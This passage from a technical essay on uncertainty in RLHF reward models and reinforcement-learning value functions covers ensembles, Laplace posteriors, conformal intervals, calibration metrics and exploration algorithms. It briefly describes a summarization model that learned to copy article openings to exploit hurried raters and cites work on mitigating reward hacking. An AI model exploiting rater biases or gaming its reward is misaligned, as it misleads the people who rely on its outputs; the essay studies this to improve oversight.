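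SGLD with the same prior can recover the spread from a single start, but slowly. Its added noise moves w1 − w2, and the prior keeps that difference from drifting without limit. The loss is steep in the direction of the sum, where its curvature over N comparisons is N × a, with a equal to 0.21 here, so stable updates need a step size of at most about 1/(N × a). In the direction of the difference, only the prior pulls on the weights, and its curvature is 1, so it takes on the order of N × a steps for the sampler's starting point to stop mattering. That is about 12,600 steps, or 13 passes through the data in batches of 64. With the smaller step size of 0.1/N, which corresponds to the SGD setting in earlier examples, it takes 600,000 steps, or 640 passes.

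The table gives the standard deviation of each answer's lead over the plain answer. An answer with features (1, 1) resembles the training data, so its correct standard deviation is close to zero.

| Method | Familiar answer (1, 1) | Confident answer (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| SGD, shared start | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped data, shared start | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Different seeds, s = 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |
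| SGLD, after one pass | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| SGLD, after thousands of passes | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| Dropout with p = 0.1, weights (1, 1) | 0.47 | 1.0 |

The SGD and seed rows assume that the step size shrinks to zero by the end of training. Dropout is the only fast method that gives the confident answer a substantial spread, but that spread comes from the size of the answer's features, not a lack of evidence.

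### From the example to real reward models

The example may explain much of the disagreement between Banerjee and Gopalan's ten scoring layers. According to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, a later version of their paper, they trained the layers for 2,060 steps with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and declined. An Adam update typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so each weight could move by about 0.01 in total. If the weights in the nine new layers started with a standard deviation of 0.02, most of them ended close to where they began.

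Small changes to 2,048 weights can fit the comparisons if they all push in a useful direction. The weights keep their random starting values in directions that the comparisons do not constrain. With internal features of typical size 2, starting weights of this scale would give the scores a variance of 0.02² × 2,048 × 2², or about 3.3, before any training. This is a rough calculation, but the result is of the same order as the variances that Banerjee and Gopalan measured. A different starting scale could have produced much more or much less disagreement from the same human judgements.

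Other reward models seldom have features that match in every comparison. More often a few comparisons separate them, so the gradient for the difference is small but not zero, and a single pass through the data may still leave the weights near their starting values.

A network trained from scratch also differs from the example because its layers interact, so small early differences can grow. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this in language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss across runs was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add and the last figure would be about 0.0105. Apparently, a small disturbance of either kind was enough to make a run develop differently. Varying either source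 alone also gave most of the benefit of ensembling. This helps explain why pretraining seeds produced more diversity than finetuning seeds in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

A shared pretrained start can also bias every copy in the same direction. If pretraining leaves w1 − w2 at 1 instead of 0, every finetuned copy in the example ends at (1.5, 0.5) and gives the confident answer a 4.5-point lead. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found inherited biases of this kind in ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma language models and others on Meta's Llama. They gave each reward model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

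Reward models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom more highly, while those based on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. One developer trained versions of both on the same preference data, and the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models' probabilities before any reward training, and again in reward models they trained themselves with identical data and settings.

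An ensemble of finetuned copies of Llama would not reveal this, because each copy would have much the same leaning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found a similar pattern in the cognitive biases of language models. The strength of the biases varied moderately across three finetuning seeds, but the average over seeds correlated strongly with the biases of the original finetuned model. Disagreement between copies measures only the variation around that average, so it misses a bias in the average itself. Comparing reward models built on different language models could reveal more, but not a bias that all of those language models share.

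### How much of the error is shared

A short calculation shows what shared error does to an uncertainty estimate. Suppose each copy's score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The expected variance between copies is (1 − ρ)σ², while the average of K copies has an error variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K.

With σ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and five copies, the standard deviation between copies is about 0.45, but the average's error has a standard deviation of 0.92. Using infinitely many copies would reduce the error's standard deviation only to 0.89. Disagreement between copies therefore understates the error by a factor of two, and we can't detect this from the copies' scores alone because we can't estimate ρ from them.

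Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the shared part for next-word prediction. They start from the average loss of the individual models and subtract the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly random. What remains is the models' avoidable loss, and it splits exactly into two parts:

(average loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − irreducible loss).

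The first part is the improvement from combining the models, which shows up as disagreement between them and is zero when they all agree. The second part is the error that remains after combining them, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

Both parts shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster, so disagreement between copies reveals a growing proportion of the error. The projected proportion for models with a trillion parameters is still only 13% to 33%, depending on the model family. These figures are extrapolated well beyond the models tested. They also depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows exactly, and plausible values widen the range to 10% to 42%.

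Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the cost of shared training. They trained small language models together up to some point, then let copies continue separately with the data in different orders. If the copies share a fraction q of their training, the proportion of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, is about

0.857 × q^0.445.

Copies that separate halfway through training lose 63% of the disagreement, and copies that share 90% of their training lose about 82%. Training only LoRA adapters after the split reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The reward models in a finetune ensemble separate after all of pretraining. The formula may not carry over to training on preference data, which uses a different objective, but it is consistent with the weak diversity that Gleave and Irving suspected and Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

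Forcing the copies to differ did not solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized similarity between models, disagreement rose, but the individual models got worse, which nearly cancelled the gain. A trigger based on disagreement would then fire more often, partly because of errors the penalty had introduced.

Training each model separately helps when a developer can afford it. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied a network that predicts how a robot will move. The original ensemble had five small output heads on one shared network, so each member shared 89% of its parameters with the others. Replacing it with five complete, independently initialised models improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of two for predictions 100 steps ahead. Even then, the spread did not give a usable error interval.

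### What an exact posterior would still miss

Better sampling or more diverse seeds can at best reproduce the posterior, whose spread can depend on the prior. In the two-feature example, the posterior's spread of 2.1 points for the confident answer came entirely from assuming a prior variance of 1 for each weight. A prior variance of 4 would have given 4.2 points. Neither a million more comparisons of the same kind nor a calibration test on similar held-out comparisons would correct a badly chosen variance, because every value of w1 − w2 predicts those comparisons equally well.

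Comparisons can't distinguish between some rewards even when they separate every feature. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect the comparisons. The scale of the rewards is also ambiguous if raters' consistency is unknown, because doubling every score gap and halving the consistency leaves every choice probability the same. A two-point gap on one topic may therefore reflect no stronger a preference than a one-point gap on a topic where raters are more careless.

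The most serious case is bias in the raters. Suppose raters choose according to r + b, where r is what they would value on reflection and b is a bias, such as a liking for length. Their comparisons determine only the sum. Raters who would value only accuracy on reflection, but are biased towards length, make exactly the same choices as unbiased raters who value both. To separate r from b, a developer needs outside information, for example from raters who have more time or can check the facts.

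Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project where this happened. Its researchers collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and the resulting model just copied the opening sentences of the article. They blamed the raters, who were under time pressure and had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Suppose such a bias adds half a point to copied summaries that deserve no advantage. After 100 comparisons between copied and original summaries, the posterior for the advantage of copying has a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so the error of 0.5 is 2.4 standard deviations. After 60,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is 0.0084, and the same error is about 60 standard deviations. The extra comparisons improve the estimate's predictions of the raters' choices, but they make the posterior a far worse measure of uncertainty about what the raters value.

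The Bradley-Terry model can also be the wrong description of how people choose. In the talk, Gopalan doubted that people have the kind of preference model in their heads that reward training assumes. A group may not have one even if each member does. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

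No set of three scores can reproduce this cycle, because A cannot score above B, B above C and C above A all at once. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and every comparison a probability of 50%, so each probability is off by 17 percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the posterior standard deviation of those probabilities is only about 0.4 points. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite general theory showing that a posterior can narrow around the best predictor the model allows even when the model is wrong, although neural networks violate some of the theory's assumptions. Reward models that give each answer a single score would all predict close to 50% here, whatever their seeds, and more comparisons would make them agree more closely.

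## How well reward-model uncertainty is calibrated when measured

Comparisons held out of training can show how well a reward model's uncertainty matches its mistakes, at least on similar data. The broadest such test is *RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, which trained reward models with four uncertainty methods and measured them all in the same way. Some of its measures depend on intervals around the scores, whose width the researchers had to choose.

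### One pair at three scales

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 for each score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's chance of winning is σ(0.8), or 69%. The interval around each score extends β × 0.3 on either side, where β is a scale that the researcher sets. Comparing the bottom of A's interval with the top of B's gives the lower bound on A's chance of winning, and the reverse gives the upper bound.

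| Scale β | Interval for A | Interval for B | Overlap | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.05 to 0.35 | No | 62% to 75% |
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 | No | 55% to 80% |
| 2 | 0.4 to 1.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 | Yes | 40% to 88% |

*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the two intervals do not overlap, meaning the lower bound is above 50%. This prediction stops being confident at a scale of 1.33, although the scores and uncertainties stay the same. *RewardUQ* used a scale of 2 for dropout and for an ensemble of scoring layers, but 0.5 for a Bayesian method, so the same scores and uncertainties would count as confident under the Bayesian method and unconfident under the other two.

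The bounds also assume the worst combination of errors. If the errors in the two scores are independent, A's lead has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42 points. The interval method instead adds the two uncertainties and gets 0.6.

### What each measure detects

Expected calibration error (ECE), which the SWAG experiments also used, ignores the intervals and checks only the predicted probabilities. With the predictions sorted into bins by probability,

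ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |f_m − p_m|,

where n_m of the n predictions fall in bin m, p_m is their average probability and f_m is the fraction that came true. If the preferred answer always came first in the data, f_m would be 1 in every bin whatever the model predicted. *RewardUQ* therefore includes each pair twice, once in each order.

The second measure, expected bound calibration error, checks the bounds. For upper bounds it is

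Σ_m (n_m / n) × max(f_m − u_m, 0),

where u_m is the average upper bound in the bin. It counts only the cases where the true frequency exceeds the bound. The error for lower bounds is the same, because reversing a pair turns a lower bound into an upper one.

Very wide bounds always pass this test, but intervals with no width can pass too. The upper bound of a zero-width interval is the predicted probability. Because every pair appears in both orders, overestimates and underestimates balance exactly, so the bound error is half the ECE. A reward model with an ECE below 2% would therefore have a bound error below 1%, the limit the researchers used when choosing settings, even if its stated uncertainty were always zero.

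The third measure sorts predictions into confident or unconfident and true or false. A useful method makes many confident true predictions and few confident false ones. *RewardUQ* combines the two rates into a ranking score. When the reward model picks the preferred answer 80% of the time, the score is approximately

0.95 × (share of correct predictions that are confident) − 0.56 × (share of wrong predictions that are confident).

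Very wide intervals score zero on this measure because they leave no confident predictions, but very narrow ones can score well. Suppose two methods each predict 80 of 100 pairs correctly. The first is confident in 40% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones, and its ranking score is 0.27. A person reviewing its 64 unconfident predictions would catch 16 of the 20 mistakes, compared with about 13 if the 64 pairs were chosen at random. The second method reports no uncertainty, so all its predictions are confident. Its ranking score is higher, at 0.40, but a person would have no unconfident predictions to review and would catch no mistakes.

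### Results across four methods

The four methods differ in which part of the reward model varies:

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of scoring heads | 20 small networks on one frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of LoRA weights, each with its own scoring layer | 4 billion |
| MC dropout | 20 masks before the final layer of a DPO policy | 4 billion |
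| Bayesian linear layer | A Gaussian posterior over one scoring layer | 32 billion |

The researchers trained each method separately on three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They started from either general-purpose Qwen3 language models or the Skywork-Reward-V2 versions of Qwen3, already finetuned on about 26 million preference pairs. For the final test, they used RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning.

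No method had the highest ranking score in every setting. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most, especially for these two methods, because they keep the language model frozen. They did well when starting from the Skywork reward models, but when starting from plain Qwen3 they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also change the weights beneath the scoring layer.

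Starting from a Skywork reward model makes the uncertainty harder to interpret. The 26 million earlier comparisons, about 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains, shaped the frozen features, and neither method treats those features as uncertain.

Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in larger models. In a closer comparison of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, however, the smaller ones gave more probabilities near 50% but were slightly overconfident when they gave probabilities further from it.

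Calibration errors were small in *RewardUQ*, whose project page reports expected calibration error below 10% and bound error below 4% across the configurations. In the closer comparison, bound error was below 1%. The main exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where bound error rose sharply. The researchers suggest that larger models can overfit.

These results also reflect how the researchers chose the settings. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, they rejected any setting with an ECE above 5% or a bound error above 1%, then picked the one with the best ranking score. A developer who trains a reward model without this selection may get worse calibration. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports an ECE of 14.5% for a reward model that was 72.3% accurate on familiar data. On RewardBench,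 *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports ECEs of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 baseline, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of its own method. That test grouped scores into bad, normal and good, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in *RewardUQ*.

The appendix to *RewardUQ* lists the best-performing settings for each of the ten starting models, and they varied widely. In the ensemble of heads, the best strength for the penalty that keeps each head near its starting weights ranged from zero to the largest value tried. The centring penalty, which *RewardUQ* calls crucial, was zero in the best settings for three of the ten models. For the Bayesian layer, the best prior precision ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, so a weight that the data do not constrain had a standard deviation between about 3 and 32. The researchers chose all these values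 by performance on familiar comparisons, which is a poor guide to how wide the intervals should be on unfamiliar ones.

### Posteriors without training noise

The Bayesian layer in *RewardUQ* gets its uncertainty from a Laplace approximation. This method finds the best-fitting scoring weights, then fits a Gaussian whose width depends on how steeply the loss rises around them. If z is the language model's internal state at the end of an answer, the Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of

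H = Σ σ′(lead) × (z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, λ is the prior precision, and σ′(lead) is the slope of the logistic function at A's predicted lead. The slope reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the answers have equal scores.

Neither batch size nor step size appears in the formula. In the earlier example, where raters split evenly over 60,000 comparisons, the data contribute 0.25 × 60,000 = 15,000 to H. The standard deviation is then 0.0082 points, or 0.082 for the rare feature, and both values match the posterior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this posterior with a simpler uncertainty set that lets the weights move equally far in every direction. That set is round, like the SGD cloud, so it misses the difference in uncertainty between the two features.

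The Laplace approximation also works in the two-feature example where all the copies made the same mistake. With a prior variance of 1, it gives the confident-sounding answer a spread of 2.1 points, the same as the exact posterior. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) similarly uses posterior width to show how many different reward functions fit the same preferences, but it approximates the posterior by variational inference.

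Computing the uncertainty also takes little extra computation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that a Bayesian last layer needs only one pass through the network for each answer, plus a calculation that grows with the square of the number of scoring weights. With 4,096 weights, that calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible compared with running the language model.

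*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving the slope σ′ out of H, which makes H easier to update as new labels arrive. Because the slope is never above 0.25, leaving it out overstates the information from each comparison at least fourfold. Where the data dominate the prior, the standard deviation is then at most half its proper size. In the 60,000-comparison example, it would be 0.0041 points. If leads were typically three points, it would be about a fifth of its proper size.

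The second distortion makes the intervals too wide. Two answers to the same prompt share many features, such as the topic, and these cancel in z_A − z_B. The comparisons therefore give no information about the weights on those features, and only the prior limits the variance of those weights. With λ = 0.01, a shared feature of size 0.1 adds a standard deviation of one point to each answer's score but no uncertainty to the lead. This extra uncertainty again comes from the free constant. Centring the average scores doesn't remove it, but calculating the uncertainty of the lead directly from z_A − z_B would. Changing the scale β cannot correct both distortions, because one narrows the intervals and the other widens them.

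*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose which answers to compare. Its reward model started from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and another reward model supplied the labels instead of people. After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy averaged between 57.7% and 59.7%, depending on the selection rule, against 56.1% when answers were chosen at random. After 3,500 comparisons, the best rule reached 63.5% and random selection 54.9%, in a single run of each.

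Cercola and colleagues did not measure calibration, so these gains provide little evidence about it. In the larger experiment, the rule that relied most on posterior variance reached only 58.7%, the lowest of their five settings. Training changed about 6 million parameters, but the posterior covered only the roughly 512 in the final layer, so the variance left out uncertainty about most of what the model had learned.

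Applying the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights accounts for some of that doubt. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) did this and reported better results than ensembles when the reward model selected the best of several answers. That tests selection rather than calibration, since a penalty for uncertainty can improve selection even when the intervals have the wrong width.

### Conformal intervals

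Instead of relying on a posterior, a developer can set interval widths from errors on held-out data. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee about how often the intervals contain the correct value. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call their version UARM. It has three steps:

1. Train the reward model to predict quantiles of an answer's rating, such as the values that 10%, 50% and 90% of ratings should fall below. Use the median as the reward.
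2. For each answer in a held-out calibration set, find the smallest number of adjacent gaps between quantiles needed to cover its actual rating, taking the narrowest block of each size.
3. Choose the number of gaps that covers at least 90% of the calibration ratings, with a small correction for sample size, and use that number for every new answer.

With 999 calibration answers, step 3 takes the 900th smallest number. The guarantee requires the new answer to be exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally probable. The new answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so its interval covers the rating at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor reward model, though its intervals will be wide.

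The guarantee holds only on average over all answers. If one answer in ten is unusual, intervals that cover 95% of ratings on routine answers but only 45% on unusual ones still cover 90% overall. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual answer as the amount of data grows, but this requires the predicted quantiles to become accurate and each answer's ratings to have a single peak.

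Training a policy breaks exchangeability, because the policy's answers stop resembling the calibration set. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts of this kind may make the intervals unreliable. Their experiments cover only rating prediction on existing datasets, so they do not show how much coverage the intervals would lose on a policy's answers.

The researchers compared UARM with dropout, ensembles and other conformal methods on three datasets of rated answers. For each method, they kept the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty and measured the prediction error on that half. The table gives the mean squared error, with R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions explain, in brackets.

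| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty | 0.611 (0.357) | 1.481 (0.563) | 0.173 (0.850) |
| MC dropout | 0.437 (0.369) | 0.949 (0.607) | 0.073 (0.863) |
| Ensemble | 0.433 (0.395) | 0.473 (0.632) | 0.110 (0.881) |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.432 (0.409) | 0.406 (0.623) | 0.147 (0.881) |
| CLEAR, another conformal method | 0.396 (0.521) | 0.432 (0.770) | 0.060 (0.940) |
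| UARM | 0.387 (0.543) | 0.383 (0.794) | 0.013 (0.985) |

UARM did best on every dataset. On HelpSteer, dropout cut the squared error by 28% but barely changed R². Together, these results imply that the ratings in the half dropout chose had a variance of about 0.69, compared with 0.95 in a random half. Dropout mostly selected answers whose ratings were close together, which are easier to predict. The ensemble's large reduction in squared error on UltraFeedback has much the same explanation.

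UARM's higher R² is better evidence, although some of the gain may come from more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. Pan and colleagues do not report how often their 90% intervals contained the actual rating, which would have tested calibration directly. The interval widths also combine disagreement among raters with uncertainty from limited data. Quantiles describe how ratings vary for similar answers, so an interval can be wide because raters disagree, even if the reward model has plenty of data.

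### What a label can reveal

UARM can check its intervals against recorded ratings, but comparisons can test only the probability that one answer beats another. If a reward model predicts that an answer's reward is between 0.7 and 1.3, human choices can't show that the true reward is outside that range, because adding the same constant to every answer's reward leaves those probabilities unchanged.

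Calibration tests usually check a reward model's probabilities only over groups of pairs. Suppose a reward model gives each of 1,000 predictions a 75% probability. Raters would agree with half of the predictions 95% of the time and with the other half 55% of the time. With one label per pair, about 750 labels would match the predictions, so the model would look perfectly calibrated even though every probability is wrong by 20 percentage points. Bounds of 74% and 76% would also have an expected error of zero, although they would not contain the correct probability for any of the pairs. This is how Gleave and Irving's ensembles could give well-calibrated probabilities while their disagreement had a correlation of only 0.36 with the error on individual pairs.

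A majority label records only which answer won, so an answer preferred by 51% of raters gets the same label as one preferred by 99%. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* warns that training on such labels harms calibration, and recommends keeping the raters' degree of confidence and penalising the squared error of the probabilities.

Math problems allow a better test, because a computer can try the same one many times. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score partly finished solutions, in *Know What You Don't Know*. They treated each score as the probability that a language model would go on to reach the correct answer. To estimate the true probability, they had the model finish each partial solution repeatedly and counted how often it succeeded.

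The leading process reward model tested was usually too optimistic. Across six language models, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 10% to 28% on MATH500, a set of familiar problems, and 24% to 51% on harder AIME competition problems. Retraining its output layer on 500 other problems to predict quantiles of the success rate reduced ECE to between 9% and 15% on MATH500 and to below 10% on AIME. Temperature scaling and similar corrections, which adjust all scores by one rule, often failed on AIME.

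Even here, a low ECE can be misleading. For the smallest language model, ECE on AIME fell to 0.4%, but only 0.4% of that model's attempts were correct, so always predicting failure would have done about as well. When each bin was given equal weight, however few predictions it contained, the error was 13%.

Park and colleagues also used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem. On MATH500, the original scores were so inflated that the system sampled only about one solution per problem, and the smallest language model got 22.8% of answers right. With the corrected scores, it got 46.2%. This was close to the 47.6% it got by always sampling 64 solutions, and it took only 64% as many samples.

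Human preferences would need a similar test, with many raters judging the same pair. For the 1,000 predictions above, ten raters per pair would usually separate the pairs with 95% agreement from those with 55%, but labelling would cost ten times as much.

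## Uncertainty about value functions in reinforcement learning

Raters can compare two finished answers, but they can't say how much reward is still to come from a position halfway through a game or a proof. A value function has to learn this from experience, and most algorithms also train it on its own later predictions. A common form is the Q-function, which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. When the agent takes that action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

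r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′ and γ discounts later rewards. If the reward is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and the best next action has a predicted value of 3, the target is 3.07. Only 0.1 of that comes from outside the network. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses an older copy of the network to calculate the target, and refreshes the copy periodically to keep training stable.

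### Why the usual Bayesian reading fails

The squared gap between prediction and target resembles the loss in an ordinary regression, but that doesn't justify treating the spread of trained networks as a posterior, because Bayes' rule assumes fixed observations. Most of each target is itself a prediction, which changes whenever the network does. The spread around the current targets can therefore be small even when those targets are wrong.

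Uncertainty can also disappear on its way from later states to earlier ones. Osband and colleagues, in the work that contains their lemma about dropout, give an example in which state 1 always leads to state 2 without any reward. With no discounting, the two states have the same value, so any doubt about state 2 applies equally to state 1. Suppose a method represents the two values as independent Gaussians and minimises their expected squared difference, which is

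(μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂².

Training adjusts only μ₁ and σ₁, and the loss is lowest when σ₁ is zero. The estimate for state 1 then has no uncertainty, however uncertain the estimate for state 2 is. Osband and colleagues note that most variational methods for reinforcement learning at the time, including dropout, used this loss. The error disappears if each sampled value function trains on its own targets, because the two values then vary together.

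The data also depend on the predictions. When the network overestimates an action's value, the agent tries the action and gets data that correct the error. But the agent stops choosing actions whose value the network underestimates, so it collects no data that would correct those errors. More training therefore doesn't reduce all errors equally.

"Distributional" algorithms, which predict the distribution of rewards an action might bring, are another source of confusion. Osband and colleagues contrast this distribution with epistemic uncertainty, using a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. After many flips, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the posterior for the average payoff narrows around 0.5, but the distribution of payoffs still has half its weight at 0 and half at 1. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) makes the same distinction and notes that researchers had not agreed on how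 to measure value uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a learned reward has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step, that γ is 0.99 and that the task never ends. The error in the value is the discounted sum of the errors in the rewards. If any two steps' errors have correlation ρ, its variance is

0.1² × [(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ²) + ρ/(1 − γ)²].

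| Correlation between steps | Standard deviation of the value's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 |

Errors mostly cancel if they are independent but accumulate if they are identical. Even a correlation of 0.01 increases the value's error by about 70%. A reward model that slightly overrates a confident tone makes the same mistake wherever that tone appears, so its errors may be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. An uncertainty estimate of 0.1 for each state is compatible with every row, so without the correlations it gives little idea of how uncertain the value is.

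Correlated errors can also make it easier to choose between actions. If two actions lead to mostly the same later states, their value estimates share errors that cancel when the agent compares them. The agent may then be able to identify the better action even when both values are very uncertain.

In language-model training, the reward usually arrives only at the last token, so errors in the reward don't accumulate this way, but errors from bootstrapped targets still can. If each token's prediction misses its target by 0.01 and γ is 1, the errors over 500 tokens add up to about 0.22 points when they are independent and 5 points when they all have the same sign. Training every prediction directly on the final score avoids this accumulation, although the targets are noisier.

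### Sampling value functions in order to explore

Most research on value uncertainty has aimed to improve exploration rather than produce accurate intervals. In the usual approach, Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible value function at random and follows it for a whole episode. If an action's value is very uncertain, some draws will assign it a high value, and the agent will try it.

A standard test is the deep-sea task, a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that goes right every time reaches the reward of 1. Random choices succeed once in 2^N episodes, or about once in a million for N = 20. An agent can do better only if its uncertainty about the last row affects its choices in the first.

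*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) analyses randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI). Before each episode, RLSVI adds Gaussian noise to every stored reward, draws random parameters from the prior, and fits a value function to the noisy data while pulling it towards those parameters. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, this gives exact posterior samples. When the value function is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, reward noise of variance v adds variance v/n to an entry with n observations, so the spread shrinks with data, unlike dropout's. RLSVI also draws the noise once per fit and reuses it at every step of the planning horizon, so a recurring reward has the same error each time. This preserves the correlations that a separate spread for each state omits.

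Their main theorem bounds regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. For a table with S states and A actions, total regret over L episodes of H steps grows no faster than H√(SAHL), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero as L grows. The bound holds on average over environments drawn from a particular prior, and it doesn't cover neural networks. The earlier *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) designed RLSVI for linear value functions, but it also proved its regret bound only for learning from scratch. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that RLSVI does not combine information as a coherent Bayesian method would.

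### Networks with random priors

Refitting a large network before every episode would take too much computation. Bootstrapped DQN instead trains several networks side by side, gives each a random half of the experience, and picks one to follow in each episode. But if the agent has never found a reward, every network may learn to predict zero, even in states the agent has never visited. Resampling failed to create disagreement in the two-feature reward model for the same reason.

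As a remedy, Osband and colleagues (2018) add a fixed, random network to each copy. Training adjusts the rest of the copy until the sum of the two outputs fits the data. The random networks keep the copies' predictions different where there are no data. The method gives exact posterior samples for linear regression with Gaussian noise, but there is no such result for deep networks.

With 20 copies, this was the only version of bootstrapped DQN that scaled well on deep-sea grids of up to 60 rows, and its learning time grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows. Pulling each copy's weights towards their random starting values, as one of the methods in *RewardUQ* does, gave little or no benefit. Dropout also performed poorly. The random networks were critical to successful exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

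These successes don't show how wide the spread should be. The user chooses the scale of the random networks, which largely determines the disagreement in unfamiliar states. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that there was no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that the method's uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. For ensembles in general, *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) derives an exact formula for the variance of infinitely wide networks trained on bootstrapped targets. The formula describes how much the random starting weights still affect predictions after training. That effect need not match the size of the errors.

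### Langevin noise in Q-learning

In *Langevin DQN*, Dwaracherla and Van Roy (2020) obtained similar exploration from a single network. Their algorithm adds Gaussian noise to each DQN weight update, as SGLD does, and always takes the action with the highest current value estimate. It clearly outperformed ordinary DQN on deep-sea grids of depth 10 to 20. With enough updates per step, it learned the grid of depth 10 in as few as 90 episodes, while random exploration takes a median of at least about 1,000. An ensemble of five such networks explored better than a bootstrapped DQN ensemble of the same size.

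Dwaracherla and Van Roy support the method with an intuitive argument rather than a proof. The size of the added noise depends on σ², the assumed variance of the noise in the targets. The rewards in the deep-sea task are not noisy, so σ² is a tuning setting there, and the researchers increased it in proportion to the depth of the grid for the main comparison. The method did worse when they multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 while keeping σ² fixed.

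One of their plots shows how poorly calibrated the spread can be. For each state in a grid of depth 10, they calculated the standard deviation of each action's value over the last ten episodes and summed them over the two actions. They capped the total at 50 to make the plot readable. No policy in this task can earn more than 0.99, so any state at the cap had at least one action whose spread was at least 25 times the largest possible return. A spread that large is absurd as an estimate of the likely error, but it does make the agent visit the state.

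*Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) proves a regret bound for a related algorithm that runs many noisy gradient steps before each episode. The proof covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. For T total steps in episodes of length H, the bound grows as d^(3/2) H^(3/2) √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

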